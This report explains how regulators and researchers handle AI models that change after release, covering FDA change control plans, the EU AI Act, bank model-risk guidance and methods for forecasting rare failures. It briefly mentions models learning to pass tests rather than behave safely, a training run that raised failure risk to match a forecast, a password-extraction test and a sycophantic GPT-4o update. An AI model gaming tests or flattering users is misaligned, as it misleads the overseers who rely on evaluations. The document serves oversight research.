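- Update logs record what a model learned after release. Firms that release separate versions can already do this, as Uber's training reports show. For an online model, the log would need every example in order, and even a complete log wouldn't explain what the examples did.
- Drift bounds would trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the tested version. KL penalties and Kaplan's measurements provide possible units, but nobody has established a distance below which a language model is safe.
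- Compartmentalisation would separate the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safe behaviour. Frozen modules and payment limits do this for some narrow tasks. In a language model, the same weights support both safety and other abilities.
- Continuous certification would give regulators a live view of the model. Companies monitor their own systems in this way, but that isn't the same as independent certification.

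The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that none of these is fully developed, and that as of January 2026 frontier models did not yet use continual learning at scale. It also warns that a model could learn from constant testing to pass tests instead of behaving safely.

The argument is strongest for online updates, which leave no fixed version to test. Releasing separate versions solves that problem only if testing can keep up. Cursor runs its own tests in each five-hour cycle, but it could release up to 67 newer versions before a two-week outside evaluation finished.

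### Training models to fail predictably

Even a test of the right version may miss its worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million causes a serious failure, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about 100. A method that Erik Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025 estimates the worst case from near misses. It gives each test input a risk score, such as the probability of a harmful reply on a suitable scale, and fits a line to the highest scores:

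log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

S(τ) is the share of inputs with a score above τ. Suppose one input in 10 scores above 2, one in 100 above 3 and one in 1,000 above 4. The share falls tenfold with each extra point, so if this pattern continues, one input in a million will score above 7.

The forecast fails if real use includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the risk that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven language models they tested, the forecast was too low.

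They therefore changed the models instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stood in for deployment. They used the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, then adjusted the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error.

Training can also make a risk forecast accurate by raising the risks themselves until they match it. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of the failure that the training was meant to prevent rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment meant to raise a risk score.

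In the main language experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training, and lowered the worst risk about as much. For agents in a simple grid world with traps, predictability training cut the error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to raise the agents' reward cut it by a factor of 15. Predictability training did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected each forecast statistically, when its factor was 52 and that of reward training was 26.

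A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 groups of prompts that the team had kept out of training.

The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the language experiments measured risk from a single token. Training also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs, so the method is most useful to a team that will make many forecasts from small tests. The method does not prevent a later update from changing the pattern of rare failures again, so the team would have to check the forecast after each new version.

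## What do regulators require of a model that keeps changing?

Regulators usually approve a product as it is on a particular day, which doesn't suit a model that keeps changing. Some therefore ask developers to describe future changes before release, which works only if the developers can foresee them. US regulation of medical devices is the best-developed example of this approach. Others, such as bank supervisors, ask mainly for monitoring after release. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches.

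### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. It evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again. A model with significant monthly updates could therefore require twelve applications a year.

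In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers get some changes to a device authorised in advance, and Congress wrote this into law in 2022. The manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, as does the version the FDA reissued in August 2025.

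The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might retrain the model on more data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a patient group that was rare in the original data. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether a person or software will apply them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

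In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release the model. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against the gradual decline known as bio-creep. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

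The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Interactions and combined effects matter because changes that look beneficial on their own can produce a bad update together, as the components of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

A plan therefore works much like a release gate that the regulator has approved in advance. The manufacturer has to predict what kind of change it will want and which tests would show that the change is safe, but not the new weights or the model's answer for each patient.

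A plan can't change a device's intended use, and the FDA believes most changes to the conditions or patients a device is meant for are too hard to assess in advance. If the invoice model were a medical device, a plan could cover monthly retraining on new verdicts. It probably couldn't cover the customs invoices that arrived when the company bought a shipping firm, because nobody anticipated them when writing the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

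### An allowed change and a disallowed one

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes it catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original device catches 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 3 points, which sets the minimum at 87 per cent. A retrained model clearly reduces false alarms and catches 895 of 1,000 test episodes, or 89.5 per cent. The manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that the true figure is at least 87.9 per cent. Because this lower bound is above the minimum, the manufacturer can release the update without a new application. If the model had caught 179 of only 200 episodes, also 89.5 per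 cent, the lower bound would be 85.9 per cent and the update would fail.

In the disallowed case, the manufacturer retrains the same model on additional data. False alarms and sensitivity stay the same, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to add this to the device's stated uses. The plan didn't mention prediction and included no method for testing it, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

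The kind of retraining the plan allowed had produced an ability that nobody had planned. The ability was welcome and the manufacturer noticed it, but a harmful side effect could appear in the same way and still pass the plan's tests.

The manufacturer must also follow the methods in its plan. In another example, a manufacturer makes an update listed in its plan to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the right answers by a different standard from the one in the protocol. That update also needs a new application.

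At least one update has followed this route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated device had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its developers also ensured that no patient's data appeared in more than one dataset and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for patient subgroups.

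### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, looked for these plans among 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found that 43 devices, or 5.4 per cent, had one, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The earliest plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

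They also checked what the public can learn about each plan. The table shows how many of the plans reported each element.

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

For about 12 of the 43 devices, a hospital couldn't find at least one of the four elements. The FDA may still have seen the missing elements, because manufacturers may leave trade secrets out of public documents. Among the devices with a notification plan, 70 per cent used changes to the label or instructions, 33 per cent used messages in the software and 30 per cent contacted users directly. Notification matters because a new version may make mistakes that doctors aren't used to watching for.

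Few manufacturers use these plans, which Dabek and colleagues call a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could generally get a plan authorised, and concluded that "unidentified barriers" remain.

Timing may be part of the reason, since the FDA published its final guidance near the end of the second of the three years studied. Some manufacturers may also plan no significant changes. Others may want to change their models but be unable to describe the changes precisely enough. That last group would be direct evidence of how hard it is to predict how a model will change, but its size can't be determined from the count.

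### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Before such a system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

A modification is substantial if the provider (usually the developer) didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. A provider can therefore avoid repeated assessments by forecasting and documenting its system's changes, much as a US manufacturer can with a change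 control plan.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that forecast has to be. Suppose a bank records that its credit model will retrain every month on new loans and that its error rate will stay below 5 per cent. That forecast covers almost any change to the model, including one that treats young applicants much worse while the average error rate stays the same. A longer list of limits would be more informative, but the bank would be more likely to exceed one of them. The article describes the FDA's plans as the most developed outside example of how to fill this gap.

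Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loop that remains. A credit model that learns only from applicants it approved has such a loop. Developers must therefore look for these loops, but they don't have to calculate how a loop will change the model.

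Article 72 of the Act also requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can check whether it still complies. This duty applies whether or not anyone foresaw how the system would change. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the requirement for a written monitoring plan and gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. Providers no longer have to follow the template, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

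The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. No one therefore knows yet how strictly authorities will read the exception for planned changes.

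Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For a model that retrains every month, it isn't obvious when a long series of updates adds up to such a change. The rules probably wouldn't cover the invoice model at all, because checking suppliers' bills isn't among the areas that Legal 500 mentions.

### Bank supervisors

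Banks used models to set prices and estimate losses long before recent advances in AI. US supervisors relied on guidance known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

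The new guidance relies on validation and monitoring. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, then compares its outputs with real outcomes. If the results deviate too far from expectations, the bank considers adjusting the model, recalibrating it (re-estimating its numbers on newer data) or rebuilding it. How often the bank validates the model depends partly on how often and how much it changes. The sections on validation and monitoring contain no separate procedure for models that update themselves, and they don't call for banks to list future changes.

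The guidance is also weaker than the FDA's plans or the EU's law. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

US bank regulators' guidance on model risk leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It would cover a bank's fraud-scoring model but not an agent that pays bills and learns through its memory. Banks have to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems under their general risk management. When the guidance came out, the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

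British supervisors are more specific about models that recalibrate themselves. The Bank of England's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since 17 May 2024, sets out expectations for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) explains that supervisors expect a bank to assess the total change from a model's automatic recalibrations over a long enough period to tell whether the bank needs to intervene.

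Suppose a loan model recalibrates every week, and its estimate of the share of borrowers who will default falls by 0.05 percentage points each time. A bank that investigates only weekly changes of more than 0.5 points would never investigate. After a year, the estimate would have fallen by 2.6 points, perhaps from 5 per cent to 2.4, and the bank might be holding too little capital. The bank could detect the fall by adding up the weekly changes, even if nobody had predicted it, but it would still need data on actual defaults to find out whether the fall was justified.

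### Changes that nobody listed

The table compares how far each approach depends on a forecast.

| Approach | What the developer or bank states in advance | What it checks later |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan (optional) | Specific changes, tests and pass marks | Each new version, and safety and performance in use |
| EU AI Act | Planned changes, if it wants to avoid a new assessment | Performance throughout the system's lifetime |
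| US bank guidance (not enforceable) | No list of future changes | Outcomes, and whether the model still suits current conditions |
| UK bank expectations | No list of automatic recalibrations | The combined effect of recalibrations over time |

None of these approaches requires a forecast of every change to the model. Even the FDA accepts a promise that a given kind of update will go ahead only if it passes specified tests. This is much easier to forecast, but it doesn't settle what happens when a model changes in a way that nobody listed.

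*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, argues that without change control plans, repeated applications could create bottlenecks and delay improvements that would help patients. But a plan saves time only on the changes it lists. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan doesn't give a device unlimited permission to learn autonomously or let a manufacturer replace its model without restriction.

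The FDA is willing to consider plans for software that updates automatically, even continuously. It regards these plans as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far the updates can go. It relies on monitoring to catch unexpected problems. It asks manufacturers how they would respond to previously unknown risks, how they would notice changes in performance for particular groups of patients, and whether they have a plan to return to an earlier version.

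People disagree about whether the FDA has enough power to oversee devices after they go on sale. Some critics believe its legal powers don't suit AI and want new ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Others think the existing powers are flexible enough. Congress has told the agency to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor performance and patient safety after deployment.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes extra monitoring only for devices that are both unpredictable and capable of seriously harming patients. Existing safety procedures would cover the rest. This would save effort, and regulators wouldn't have to predict any particular change. They would still have to judge which devices are likely to behave unexpectedly, and if they wrongly judged a risky device to be predictable, it would get no extra monitoring.

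Generative AI makes that judgement harder because its possible outputs are so varied. As of June 2026, the FDA didn't appear to have authorised any device that uses it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people want such devices to have an entirely new framework that treats them more like healthcare providers than equipment.
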